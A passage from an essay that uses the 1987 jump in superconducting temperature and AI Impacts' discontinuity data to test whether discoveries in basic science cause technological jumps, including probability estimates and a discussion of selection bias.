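Here Θ is a temperature that reflects how fast the atoms can vibrate, N is the number of electron states available for pairing, and V is the strength of the attraction. If Θ is 300 K and NV is 0.3, the critical temperature is about 12 K. Raising NV to 0.4 increases it to 28 K, and the formula has no cutoff at 30 K.

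In practice, raising one of these quantities without lowering another is difficult. Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), in *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, explain that a crystal with a high Θ tends to be very hard, which makes V small. Increasing N or V may make the crystal change structure or even collapse. Arguments for a ceiling therefore needed additional assumptions about which materials could exist.

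In 1968 William McMillan of Bell Labs extended the theory to stronger attractions and calculated maximum temperatures of 9.2, 22, 28 and 40 K for classes of material represented by lead, niobium, niobium–tin and vanadium–silicon. He did not rule out higher temperatures in other classes. People sometimes cite his work as the origin of the 30 K limit, but Zheng and Zheng (2020) point out in *Notes on superconducting hydrides*, a letter to *Physics Today*, that he never gave 30 K as a maximum.

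Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson made a more general case in 1972. One of their arguments gave a limit of only about 10 K, but they dismissed it in the same paper, according to Moussa and Cohen (2018), in *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*. Another was that the interaction that pairs the electrons also slows the vibrations. *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) puts this effect into a formula:

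ω² = Ω² (1 − 2λ)

Ω is the frequency the vibrations would have without the interaction, λ is the interaction's strength and ω is the resulting frequency. At a λ of 0.3, the interaction lowers the frequency by about 37 per cent. At 0.5, the frequency falls to zero and the crystal becomes unstable. Values typical of the best superconductors of the early 1970s give a maximum critical temperature of about 25 K. Materials with stiffer bonds and lighter atoms start from a much higher Ω, so by the same reasoning their limit is much higher.

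Physicists disagree about how firm a limit Cohen and Anderson intended. Flores-Livas, Boeri and colleagues (2019), in *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure*, describe it as a hard limit of 25 K that rested on misconceptions and held the field back for decades. By contrast, *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* notes that Cohen and Anderson expected strong attraction to turn most materials into insulators but never ruled out exceptions.

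Other physicists had corrected much of this before 1986. In *Transition temperature of strong-coupled superconductors reanalyzed* (1975), Philip Allen and Robert Dynes calculated that the frequency of the vibrations does not limit the critical temperature, and called one of McMillan's limits "spurious". In Moscow, David Kirzhnits showed in 1976 that a stability condition used in the 1972 paper was wrong. Igor Mazin, then a student there, recalls in *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007) that many people still expected a complete theory to produce a "sensible" limit of around 30 K.

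People at the time did believe in the ceiling, although it did not follow from BCS theory. According to *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature* (2021), almost everyone in 1986 thought that the usual mechanism could not work above 30 or 40 K. The belief even affected equipment. Paul Chu of the University of Houston told Riordon, for *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, that low-temperature laboratories seldom calibrated their thermometers above 25 K. The main change in 1986 was to an expectation based on the materials that people had already tried.

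### From metals to oxides

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked at IBM's research laboratory in Rüschlikon, near Zurich, and had little to do with the search for better superconducting metals. They specialised in oxides, most of which don't conduct electricity. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), they explain that they saw little point in pursuing metallic compounds when nobody had beaten the record since 1973.

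Bednorz and Müller also had a positive reason to try oxides, and it came from BCS theory, which supposedly ruled out the result they got. In 1973 and 1975, chemists had found two superconducting oxides with critical temperatures of 13 K. These had few electrons available for pairing, so by the BCS formula the attraction between the electrons had to be unusually strong. Bednorz and Müller thought they could make it stronger still with certain ions of nickel, iron or copper, which distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them.

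Bednorz and Müller began with oxides of lanthanum and nickel in 1983 and found no superconductivity for more than two years. By 1985 they were wondering whether what they were looking for existed. Late that year Bednorz came across an article by three French chemists, Michel, Er-Rakho and Raveau, about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. The chemists, who were interested in the oxide as a catalyst, had found that it conducted like a metal from 300 °C down to −100 °C, which is still about 140 degrees above the temperature at which Bednorz and Müller later found superconductivity.

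Bednorz made a series of samples within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and then Bednorz's holiday delayed the measurements. In January 1986 he saw the resistance of one sample fall by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, the two men had changed the composition and the heat treatment so that the fall began at a higher temperature, 35 K. They were also lucky that their method of preparation produced a mixture, because the superconducting part of it was not the compound they had been trying to make.

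They called their paper "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O System", and they had reason to be cautious. The resistance reached zero only at around 10 K, according to Europhysics News (1988), and there had been many false alarms before. In the 1970s the Soviet physicist Aleksander Rusakov reported signs of superconductivity at up to 90 K in copper chloride, but the effect became harder to find as the samples improved. Mazin suspects in hindsight that a trace of some copper oxide in the bad samples was superconducting. The Zurich result received little attention until groups in Tokyo and Houston confirmed it at the end of 1986.

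Chu's group in Houston then squeezed the material. Its critical temperature rose to 40 K and then to 52 K, and a given increase in pressure raised it more than ten times as much as in metallic superconductors. This suggested that Chu could get a similar effect at normal pressure by replacing some of the atoms with smaller ones, which would pull the crystal together from inside. Replacing barium with strontium raised the critical temperature, but replacing it with calcium lowered it. Chu also planned to replace lanthanum with yttrium.

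The group had already seen brief signs of superconductivity at higher temperatures. In November 1986, the resistance of some mixed samples had dropped at around 70 K. On 12 January 1987, another sample showed magnetic signs of superconductivity at up to about 96 K, but the sample degraded and the signal was gone the next day. At the end of January, Maw-Kuen Wu, a former student of Chu's, and his own students Jim Ashburn and T. J. Torng tested an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. It became superconducting at 93 K. To check, they replaced the liquid helium in their apparatus with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, and the resistance still fell to zero.

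Chu had been trying to shrink a material's crystal structure by replacing atoms with smaller ones. This led to the right elements, but not for the reason he expected. The new compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, has a quite different crystal structure, so *Ion-size effects on cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2013) describes the discovery as accidental. Further substitutions produced other copper oxides, or cuprates, that superconduct above 100 K, including one containing mercury that reached 133 K in 1993. According to Chu and colleagues, researchers had found more than 200 superconducting cuprates by 2015.

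### Where the 140 years come from

AI Impacts treated the record temperature as a linear trend. It rose from 4.2 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, or 0.41 K a year. One year later, the yttrium compound raised it by another 58 K. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 141 years, so it came about 140 years ahead of the trend.

The same method gives very different results for the materials just before and just after it. The published figures follow if the past rate always runs from 1911 to the previous record:

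| Material | New record | Gain | Past rate, per year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanthanum–barium–copper oxide, 1986 | 35 K | 12 K | 0.31 K | 26 years |
| Yttrium–barium–copper oxide, 1987 | 93 K | 58 K | 0.41 K | 140 years |
| Bismuth–calcium–strontium–copper oxide, 1987 | 105 K | 12 K | 1.17 K | 10 years |

The first material and the last, the bismuth compound, each raised the record by about 12 K. The first was more years ahead of the past trend, even after subtracting 13 years for the wait since 1973, because the 1987 jump had nearly tripled the past rate by the time the bismuth compound appeared. At the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year, the bismuth compound would have been 29 years ahead. AI Impacts also describes a new trend in its data starting in 1986. Measured only against the 58 K gained between 1986 and 1987, the bismuth compound would have been less than three months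 ahead.

Other reasonable choices change the size of the main jump. These are some alternatives, calculated with the same formula:

| Treatment of the record | Jump in 1987 |
|---|---|
| One step from 23.2 K to 93 K, as if the 1986 material had not existed | 214 years |
| AI Impacts' calculation | 140 years |
| Previous record of 40 K, which strontium compounds approached in late 1986 | 110 years |
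| Previous record of 52 K, from Chu's experiments under pressure | about 65 years |
| Exponential trend instead of a linear one | 34 years |

The exponential figure is probably too low. An exponential curve from 4.2 K in 1911 to 23.2 K in 1973 passes through 9.6 K in 1941, whereas a straight line passes through 13.4 K, which is closer to the actual record of 16 K. It is less clear whether to count results under pressure. AI Impacts' longer series includes a hydrogen sulphide that needs very high pressure, and by that standard Chu's 52 K should count too.

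A missed measurement also affects the trend. Magnesium diboride is a simple compound with a critical temperature of 39 K, which researchers discovered only in 2001. Chemists had measured its heat capacity in 1957. The measurements could have revealed its superconductivity, but did not capture the sudden change that occurs at the critical temperature, as *Crystal Chemistry at High Pressure* (2023) recounts. If someone had noticed it then, the record would have risen by 0.76 K a year up to 1957, the Zurich material would not have set a record at all, and the jump to 93 K would have been worth only 41 years. (This assumes that nobody would have used the earlier discovery to find something better, which they might well have done.)

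The 1987 advance was more than ten years ahead of the previous trend under every one of these treatments, so it was clearly a discontinuity. But it is so close to the threshold for a large discontinuity that its classification as large is much less certain than that of nuclear weapons. This matters because it is one of only two of Grace's ten events that followed new physics.

### A small surprise and then a large gain

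A year before the jump, Bednorz and Müller showed that an unexpected class of materials could superconduct at an unexpectedly high temperature, but their own material was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The jump came when other people searched that class for better materials.

This differs from nuclear weapons, where the first working device was already thousands of times more powerful than anything before it. With superconductors, a weak version came first, but it hardly affected the trend because the search that followed was so fast. Researchers could make a sample in a day and test it soon afterwards, whereas producing fissile material required factories. According to the Nobel Prize press release for 1987, hundreds of laboratories were soon working on similar materials.

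The weak version also came first partly by chance. The lanthanum compound gave clues about where to look, but the yttrium compound could have been found without it. If Bednorz had mixed yttrium into his copper oxides in 1985, the surprise and the jump would have been the same event. He and Müller had put yttrium into their nickel oxides while trying to make the electrons less mobile.

The case supports the view that a discovery can make possible a level of performance that refining the old technology would not reach. All the superconductors that worked above 77 K at normal pressure in 2015 were cuprates. After more than a century of work on conventional superconductors, the best one at normal pressure is still magnesium diboride, which works up to 39 K. Continued work on metals would probably not have produced a superconductor that works at 93 K by now.

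Theory contributed little to the jump. Physicists still do not agree on how cuprates work, and Flores-Livas and colleagues attribute their high critical temperatures to several interacting effects, of which vibrations are only one. The discovery did not depend on better instruments either. Groups in Bordeaux and the Soviet Union had studied layered copper oxides for catalysis in the 1970s. The materials were available for years before anybody cooled the right one far enough, so the potential gain grew in the meantime, much as the expected benefit of an atomic weapon grew while physicists thought such weapons impossible.

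AI Impacts finds that the rate of progress rose from 0.41 K to 5.7 K a year with the yttrium compound. The faster progress did not last. At normal pressure the record stood at 133 K from 1993 until 2026, when it reached 151 K. That is a rise of 18 K in 33 years, or 0.55 K a year, which is not much faster than before 1986. The record rose quickly as researchers explored the cuprates, then almost stopped rising when they had found the best ones. Wu told Riordon that he suspected another substantial leap would need another unknown class of materials.

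### Is a record temperature a capability?

The higher critical temperature immediately allowed people to use liquid nitrogen as a coolant instead of liquid helium. The Nobel Prize press release describes liquid nitrogen as considerably cheaper, more efficient and easier to handle. The important threshold was 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. The yttrium compound's critical temperature of 93 K was above it, while the lanthanum compound's was only 35 K. The later rise to 133 K therefore made much less difference to the choice of coolant.

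A superconducting wire also stops working if the magnetic field around it or the current through it becomes too strong. *Chemistry and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2010) explains that these limits depend heavily on the material's fine structure as well as its composition. Researchers at Bell Labs found that the first pure sample of the yttrium compound could carry just over 1,100 amperes per square centimetre in liquid nitrogen, according to *The Identification of the First 90K Superconductor* (1993). Ordinary copper house wiring carries roughly the same. Cuprates are also brittle ceramics, so they are much harder than metals to make into wire.

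As a result, the older materials stayed in use. Most hospital scanners still use magnets made of niobium–titanium, a metal alloy cooled with liquid helium. So does the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that opened in 2008, twenty-one years after the jump. In 2015 Chu and colleagues still described mainly prototype devices. They considered the yttrium family the best cuprates for applications because they are robust and perform well in strong magnetic fields, even though the mercury compound's critical temperature is about 40 K higher.

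Manufacturers now sell tape coated with yttrium-family superconductors. A few cities have short power cables that use cuprates cooled with liquid nitrogen, and builders of experimental fusion reactors wind magnets from the coated tape. They often run these magnets at around 20 K, because the tape carries far more current in a strong field when it is that cold. The main benefit of the 1987 material here is a stronger magnet, which the record temperature does not measure.

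By the definitions used here, the 93 K material was a capability, but a narrow one at first. Using it as evidence that science causes jumps in technology is also a problem, because the metric records the highest temperature at which anybody has observed superconductivity, so finding a new material and setting a new record can be the same act. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, almost seven years and a vast industrial programme separated the discovery of fission from the first bomb. A graph of the strength of commercial magnets, or of the cost of carrying a current, would be a better test. Cuprate wire spread slowly, which suggests that neither graph would show a comparable jump in 1987.

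### Hydrides and the role of theory

The highest records since 1993 have come from hydrides, compounds rich in hydrogen, under extreme pressure. According to BCS theory, light atoms help superconductivity survive at higher temperatures because they vibrate fast, and hydrogen is the lightest. In the late 1960s Neil Ashcroft and Vitaly Ginzburg discussed whether hydrogen, if compressed until it became a metal, might superconduct at room temperature. Calculations about metallic hydrogen first led Müller to take the possibility of superconductivity near 100 K seriously. The pressure needed to make the metal was out of reach. In 2004 Ashcroft proposed using compounds in which other atoms already hold the hydrogen close together, so that less outside pressure is needed.

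Flores-Livas and colleagues describe how theory then guided the search. Computers could now predict which crystal structures would be stable under pressure, how their atoms would vibrate and how strongly the vibrations would bind electrons. For the 53 elements known to be superconductors, these calculations usually come within 20 per cent of the measured critical temperature. Experimenters could therefore concentrate on a few promising compounds. They found superconductivity in a hydrogen sulphide at 203 K in 2015 and in a lanthanum hydride at about 250 K in 2018. By the end of 2019, theorists had predicted superconductivity in 61 compounds of hydrogen and one other element, and experimenters had measured it in hydrides of seven elements.

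These discoveries disproved the old temperature ceiling for conventional superconductors, which the cuprates had not strictly done because they work differently. The new materials were also closer to the trend than the cuprates had been. The record under any pressure had been 164 K since 1994, for the mercury cuprate. If the past rate is measured from 1911, the 203 K material was not a discontinuity, and the 250 K material was about 21 years ahead of the trend. But the cuprates had already made the past rate much steeper, so the comparison is unfair and doesn't show that progress is smoother when theory can guide it.

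Hydrides are useless for wires because of the pressures they need to superconduct. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, cite a report of superconductivity at up to 260 K in lanthanum hydride at 190 gigapascals, nearly two million times atmospheric pressure. *Bounds on Tc in the Eliashberg theory of Superconductivity. I* (2024) gives 250 K as the verified record for the same family. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, report that a lanthanum-scandium hydride had critical temperatures of 271 to 298 K at pressures of 195 to 266 gigapascals. They saw zero resistance, found that a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as expected of a superconductor, and repeated the result in thirteen runs. If the result holds, this hydride is the first room-temperature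 superconductor.

Such claims need independent confirmation, because the field has a poor record with them. In June 1987, months after the real jump, *Superconductivity at 155 K* (Ovshinsky, Young and colleagues, 1987) reported zero resistance in an yttrium cuprate containing fluorine, but the result never gained general acceptance. *Nature* has retracted two papers, from 2020 and 2023, that claimed superconductivity near room temperature in other hydrides. A trend based on announcements alone would include several jumps that never happened.

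The current record at normal pressure, 151 K, comes from Deng and colleagues, a team that includes Chu. They took crystals of the mercury cuprate about a tenth of a millimetre across and squeezed them between diamonds, which raised the critical temperature above 150 K. They then cooled the crystals to 4.2 K and released the pressure quickly, and the crystals kept most of the increase. The best result came from a crystal squeezed to 18.9 gigapascals. When the team released the pressure at 77 K instead, a crystal's critical temperature was only 139 K.

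The improved state does not last well. One sample's transition temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after the researchers warmed it to room temperature, and they measured about 140 K when they took a sample out of the diamond press. Another experiment showed a possible transition at 172 K, which they could not reproduce. The 2026 record is a real observation of superconductivity at normal pressure, but engineers cannot build anything with the material yet. The record also came later than the earlier trend implied, since a straight line from 1911 to 1993, extended forward, passes 151 K in about 2004.

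### A new estimate of the limit

Physicists are again estimating the highest critical temperature a conventional superconductor could have at normal pressure. Recent estimates from fundamental limits had been 300 to 600 K. In *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (2025), Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues calculated the relevant properties of more than 20,000 metals. If a material combined the fastest average vibrations in their data with a strong but attainable coupling between those vibrations and the electrons, McMillan's formula would give it a critical temperature of about 260 K.

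No material in the data came close to that combination. Fast vibrations usually came with weak coupling, and strong coupling with slow vibrations. The best compromises were two hydrides, one of lithium and silver and the other of lithium and gold, with predicted critical temperatures of 83 to 116 K, depending on the compound and the method. Both are unstable, and nobody has made either. The team concludes that a conventional superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure is extremely unlikely, though no fundamental law forbids one. *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, a summary by the Centro de Física de Materiales, one of the institutes involved, puts the practical limit at about 100 to 120 K.

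This estimate has a much better basis than the ceiling of the 1970s, which relied on a handful of known metals. But it is also partly a generalisation from the materials examined so far, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not comprehensive. It also applies only to conventional superconductors. The mercury cuprate had already passed 120 K in 1993, by a mechanism that the calculation does not cover.

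## The case for coincidence, from the number of discoveries

Scientists make many discoveries, and any kind of advance has some small chance of causing a jump in technology. Even if a discovery is only as likely to cause one as a new ship or bridge, a few discoveries will do so, and people who read a list of large jumps will notice them. This argument is about discoveries as a group, and it is compatible with some jumps following discoveries for a reason. The bomb of 1945 depended on fission, and the superconductor of 1987 belonged to a class of materials that physicists had only just begun to take seriously.

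If a winning lottery ticket happens to be blue, that is no reason to buy blue tickets unless they win more often than others. Similarly, physics explains why fission made explosives thousands of times more powerful, but this doesn't show that the next important discovery is likely to cause a similar jump in another technology.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a discovery caused a jump. If scientists made about 70 important discoveries in the twentieth century, as Grace estimated, they made about five in an average seven-year period, so almost any jump in that century came soon after several discoveries. The George Washington Bridge, for example, opened two years after Edwin Hubble published his law of the expanding universe, but the two were unrelated. It is more informative to check whether the jump used the discovery. Six of Grace's ten large jumps happened in the twentieth century,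 and two of those six used physics that was less than ten years old.

### Counting the discoveries

Grace got her figure of 70 by glancing at a list that she linked but did not name. The list included penicillin, so it wasn't confined to physics. It was probably Wikipedia's general timeline of scientific discoveries, which includes both penicillin and the first pulsar, though this is a guess. A copy from November 2016, *Timeline of scientific discoveries*, has 52 entries for the twentieth century. Editors may have added more before Grace wrote in April 2020, or she may have slightly overestimated the number.

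The entries differ in scope. Albert Einstein's work of 1905 has one entry, although it covers special relativity, Brownian motion and the photoelectric effect. Penicillin has two, one for Alexander Fleming's discovery in 1928 and one for Howard Florey's mass production in 1945. The list also includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the transistor, which was an invention.

Other lists give very different totals. One public timeline has about a hundred entries for the twentieth century even though it covers only physics. It lists nuclear fission twice, under 1938 and 1939, and has a separate entry for the first use of the term "Standard Model". In *A Century of Nature*, Garwin and Lincoln picked only twenty-one discoveries, all from papers in a single journal.

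Nobel prizes don't help much in measuring the number of discoveries. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the physics prize for 94 of the years from 1901 to 2000. That number mainly reflects the rule of one prize a year, and would have been about the same if there had been half as many discoveries. The Academy has also given the prize for inventions, including an automatic regulator for lighthouse lamps in 1912.

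So a reasonable person could say the century had 21 major discoveries or more than 100. Longer lists include less important discoveries, and there is no objective cutoff for what counts as major.

### Discoveries that let people do something new

Grace suspected that many fewer than 70 discoveries had immediately involved a new capability. The general timeline allows a rough check. Suppose an entry counts if, within ten years, people outside the discoverers' own specialty were using it to do something that nobody could do before. About thirteen of the 52 entries pass:

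| Entry | What people could now do | New picture of nature? |
|---|---|---|
| Arsphenamine, 1907 | treat syphilis with a synthetic drug | no |
| Haber process, 1909 | make ammonia from nitrogen in the air on an industrial scale | no |
| X-ray diffraction, 1912 | work out how atoms are arranged in a crystal | yes |
| Insulin, 1922 | keep people with severe diabetes alive | arguably |
| Neutron, 1932 | make new radioactive tracers for biology | yes |
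| Nuclear fission, 1938 | build reactors and atomic bombs | yes |
| Mass production of penicillin, 1945 | give the drug to ordinary patients | no |
| Transistor, 1947 | replace vacuum tubes in amplifiers | arguably |
| HeLa cells, 1951 | grow human cells indefinitely in a laboratory | no |
| Polio vaccine, 1952 | protect people against polio | no |
| Polymerase chain reaction, 1983 | copy a chosen piece of DNA many times over | no |
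| High-temperature superconductors, 1986 | cool a superconductor with liquid nitrogen | yes |
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | clone a mammal from an adult cell | yes |

Fleming's discovery of penicillin fails the test because doctors did not use the drug regularly until more than ten years later. It would pass with a limit of fifteen years. The discoveries of superconductivity in 1911 and the structure of DNA in 1953 also took too long to be put to use. Other people's tables would differ slightly, since Claude Shannon's theory of communication, for example, could be included or left out, but a count much above twenty seems unlikely.

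Only five of the thirteen clearly changed what scientists believed nature contains or permits. The rest are mostly drugs, methods and devices. The physics timeline is nearly twice as long as the general one, but by the same rule only about five of its entries quickly gave people a new capability: the neutron, the electron microscope, fission, the maser and laser, and high-temperature superconductors. Most of its other entries are particles, theories or objects in the sky.

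These numbers support Grace's suspicion and weaken the case for coincidence. Two jumps would be unremarkable among 70 discoveries but a very high proportion of five. Relying on that proportion would be risky, though, because someone who already knows about the bomb and the ceramic superconductors can easily and unintentionally choose a rule that keeps those two and removes nearly everything else.

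### Whether major discoveries have become rarer

In the general timeline, the number of entries falls from 35 for the first half of the twentieth century to 17 for the second, but in the physics timeline it rises slightly, from 47 to 52. The decline in the general timeline may reflect a real fall in discoveries, or its editors may be slower to recognise the importance of recent work.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a much larger study in *Nature*, covering 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They gave a paper a high score if later papers cited it but not the older work it built on, since it then seems to have replaced that work. A paper scored low if later papers cited both. The average score fell steeply between 1945 and 2010.

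Critics think problems with the data cause much of the fall in scores. Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in 2024 that a paper automatically gets the highest possible score when a database lists no references for it, and that this happens more often with older papers. Other critics argue that scores fall simply because authors now cite more works. Park and his co-authors maintain that the decline remains after corrections.

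The coincidence argument depends more on the total number of major discoveries than on how disruptive the average paper is. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the number of ordinary ones grew. If they are right, scientists were making about as many discoveries that could cause a jump in technology in 2010 as in 1945.

Grace counts nine events since 1900 that caused robust discontinuities of any size, and seven of them happened by 1960. A decline in important discoveries probably doesn't explain why so many came early, because most of the nine didn't use a recent discovery.

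### The chance of two jumps

Whether two jumps are too many for coincidence depends on how often ordinary advances cause them. The best available figure comes from Grace, who found that, on average, 1.4 per cent of new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities. In trends with at least one such discontinuity, the average was 4.9 per cent.

Suppose that each of n discoveries has the same chance p of causing a large jump, and that they don't affect each other. The chance that two or more of them do so is:

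P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With 70 discoveries, each with a 1.4 per cent chance of a jump, the expected number of jumps is about one. The chance of no jumps is 37 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is also 37 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of two or more.

| Number of relevant discoveries | Chance of two or more jumps, at 1.4% each | At 4.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (physics timeline) | 41% | 96% |
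| 70 (Grace's estimate) | 26% | 86% |
| 52 (general timeline) | 16% | 73% |
| 20 | 3% | 26% |
| 13 (those that soon gave a capability) | 1% | 13% |

At 26 per cent, nobody would look for a special explanation. At 1 or 3 per cent, most people would.

The same figures allow a comparison between coincidence and a specific alternative, that discoveries are five times as likely as ordinary advances to cause a large jump, which gives each discovery a 7 per cent chance. With 70 relevant discoveries, the probability of exactly two jumps is about 18 per cent at the ordinary rate and about 9 per cent at the higher rate, which would produce about five jumps on average. Finding two is then mild evidence against the alternative. With 20 relevant discoveries, the probabilities are about 3 per cent and 25 per cent, so finding two favours the alternative by almost nine to one.

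Two jumps can therefore be evidence for or against the idea that discoveries are especially likely to cause jumps, depending on how many discoveries had a fair chance to cause one. People who disagree about Grace's pattern may be disagreeing about that number.

### Why this is an illustration and not a test

The 1.4 per cent is a rate per new value of a metric, such as a taller building or a faster crossing, not per discovery. One discovery can lead to many new values or to none. The copper oxides set three records for superconducting temperature in 1986 and 1987 alone, and only one of the three was a large jump. The transistor must have affected dozens of measurable things.

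If each discovery leads to ten new data points instead of one, its chance of causing at least one large jump rises to about 13 per cent. With 20 discoveries, the chance of two or more jumps then rises from 3 per cent to about 76 per cent. But the researchers followed only 38 trends, and a discovery that affected none of them could not have appeared in the results. If only seven of the 70 discoveries affected a trend, and each led to a single data point, the chance of two or more jumps would fall to 0.4 per cent. Nobody has the data to tell which of these assumptions is right.

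The chance of coincidence can also be estimated from years instead of data points. Grace found about 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year. If each discovery affects one trend, and a jump looks connected only if it comes within seven years, each discovery has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being followed by such a jump by coincidence. The chance of two or more such jumps is then about 9 per cent with 70 discoveries and about 1 per cent with 20. These figures are probably too low, because Grace's average includes many centuries of slow progress and most of the jumps happened after 1800.

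Discoveries also depend on each other, although the formula treats them as separate draws. The discovery of fission, for example, depended on the discovery of the neutron. It isn't clear whether the bomb should count as one success in two attempts or, if both discoveries belong to one line of research, as one success in one attempt.

A more basic problem is that the idea came from the same list people would use to test it. Grace looked at ten jumps and noticed that two had something in common. She was looking for patterns of every kind, and her post describes eight circumstances in which discontinuities seemed more common, then lists more than a dozen further questions. If someone looks for twenty unrelated patterns, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing by luck, at least one will appear about 64 per cent of the time.

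One of Grace's eight circumstances is that Isambard Kingdom Brunel was somehow involved. His ship, the *Great Eastern*, later laid the transatlantic cable of 1866, so he is connected with two of the ten large jumps, the ship and the cable. Basic science is also connected with two. Grace considered whether the ship and the cable might be related, perhaps because the time and place were unusually good for ambitious individuals, but nobody would forecast technology from this pattern. Basic science is a much more plausible cause than Brunel because of the physics, since the count is the same for both.

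A proper test would sort all the data points, including the unremarkable ones, by whether they relied on a recent discovery in basic science, and compare how often each group jumped. There are probably about a thousand data points, since the fourteen large robust discontinuities occurred at a rate of 1.4 per cent. Suppose that 50 of them relied on such a discovery. Two jumps among those 50 would be 4 per cent, and the other twelve jumps among the remaining 950 would be about 1.3 per cent, so data points that relied on a discovery would look three times as likely to be jumps. But if the superconductor of 1987 fell below the hundred-year threshold, as it does under some reasonable treatments of the record, the 4 per cent would become 2 per cent and most of the difference would disappear.

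### How the two cases entered the collection

AI Impacts found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of its 38 trends, partly because it had chosen trends that looked likely to contain one. This selection affects the question about science in two opposing ways.

First, it makes jumps look more common than they are, so the benchmark of 1.4 per cent is probably too high for an ordinary technology. A lower benchmark would make two jumps after discoveries harder to attribute to chance. If the benchmark were halved to 0.7 per cent, the chance of two or more jumps after 70 discoveries would fall from 26 per cent to 9 per cent.

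Second, it gives discoveries that caused jumps a much better chance of being examined. Someone who knows that superconductors suddenly improved in 1987 may suggest them to a project that collects sudden improvements. Hardly anyone would suggest the neutrino or the Hayflick limit (the number of times a normal human cell can divide). Penicillin is one of the few discoveries the researchers investigated and found to have caused no jump, and they chose it because they thought it might have. A collection made this way includes many of the successes but few of the failures, so two successes are less impressive than they seem.

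This is less of a problem for the eight large jumps added after the first two cases, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. Those eight are closer to fresh evidence, and none of them depended on a recent discovery in basic science.

If half of all large jumps came from new science, the chance that none of eight did would be 0.4 per cent. If a fifth did, it would be 17 per cent, and if a tenth did, 43 per cent. So the later cases are strong evidence that new science is not the usual cause of large jumps, but they are compatible with it causing one in five or one in ten. They are also an odd sample, since half of them are Atlantic crossings and one is a pyramid that long predates physics.

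Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who contributed cases to the project, described the same difficulty in an earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He had heard of the *Great Eastern* through a Facebook group because the ship was surprising, and he warned that such an example is little evidence of how common jumps are. He also collected record times for travelling around the world and found four possible discontinuities. They came when later sailors followed the first two expeditions, when liners and trains replaced ships of exploration, when aircraft replaced liners and trains, and when Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. Their sizes depend on the shape of the assumed trend. The 1870 jump, for example, equals 740 years of progress if progress is measured in days saved, and 1,986 years if it is measured in halvings of the time.

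Sempere was most confident about the jump that aircraft caused in 1931, which was equal to 11 or about 40 years of progress. None of the four jumps came directly from a new discovery about nature. They add to the evidence that technologies can jump without such a discovery, but they all come from transport, which the project had already examined more than most fields.

### A survey of fifty technologies

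Sempere later tried to avoid the problem by starting from a list made without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever progressed discontinuously. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

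He guessed that about a third of the 12 would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard. That gives four in 50, or 8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of the project's trends. He also thought this stricter standard went too far, because a real jump can fail it just for lack of good records. He gave the example of the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

The survey covered more kinds of technology than AI Impacts did, but less carefully. Sempere did not calculate the size of each jump, and he acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might have made him see too many. A member of AI Impacts compared results for the eight of his 50 technologies that the project had also investigated. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly having a big discontinuity, while the project had found discontinuities in only three, though all three were large and robust. The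 same person suspected that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, were so broad that a jump somewhere in them was almost inevitable. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of both the broad and the narrow categories.

If jumps are only a quarter as common in ordinary technologies as in AI Impacts' trends, the benchmark might fall from 1.4 to 0.35 per cent, and the chance of two or more large jumps among 70 discoveries would be less than 3 per cent. This calculation would overstate the evidence against coincidence, because the two jumps came from a search that favoured jumps, while the lower rate came from one that did not. A fair comparison would need a sample of discoveries chosen with as little regard to jumps as the Wikipedia editors showed in choosing technologies.

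Some of the cases Sempere called big did use new science. He thought the first possible jump in radio came when Guglielmo Marconi realised that people could communicate with electromagnetic waves. Heinrich Hertz had demonstrated these waves in 1887, less than ten years before Marconi's first experiments. Radar used the same waves, but Sempere attributed its sudden improvement to enormous state funding during the Second World War, about half a century after Hertz. He also counted aviation as a big case, and there the Wright brothers made rapid progress without a comparable discovery.

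The waiting times in the survey suggest that big jumps seldom come at the start of a technology. Sempere measured the time from the start of each technology except printing, or from 1750 for older ones, to its first big discontinuity. The eleven waits averaged 88 years and ranged from 13 to 163, with only one under 30. The wait between the discovery of fission and the bomb was less than seven years, shorter than all eleven. But a technology often doesn't start with a scientific discovery, and the 1750 starting point is arbitrary, so the waits are only weak evidence about how quickly science causes jumps.

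### A real mechanism that rarely operates

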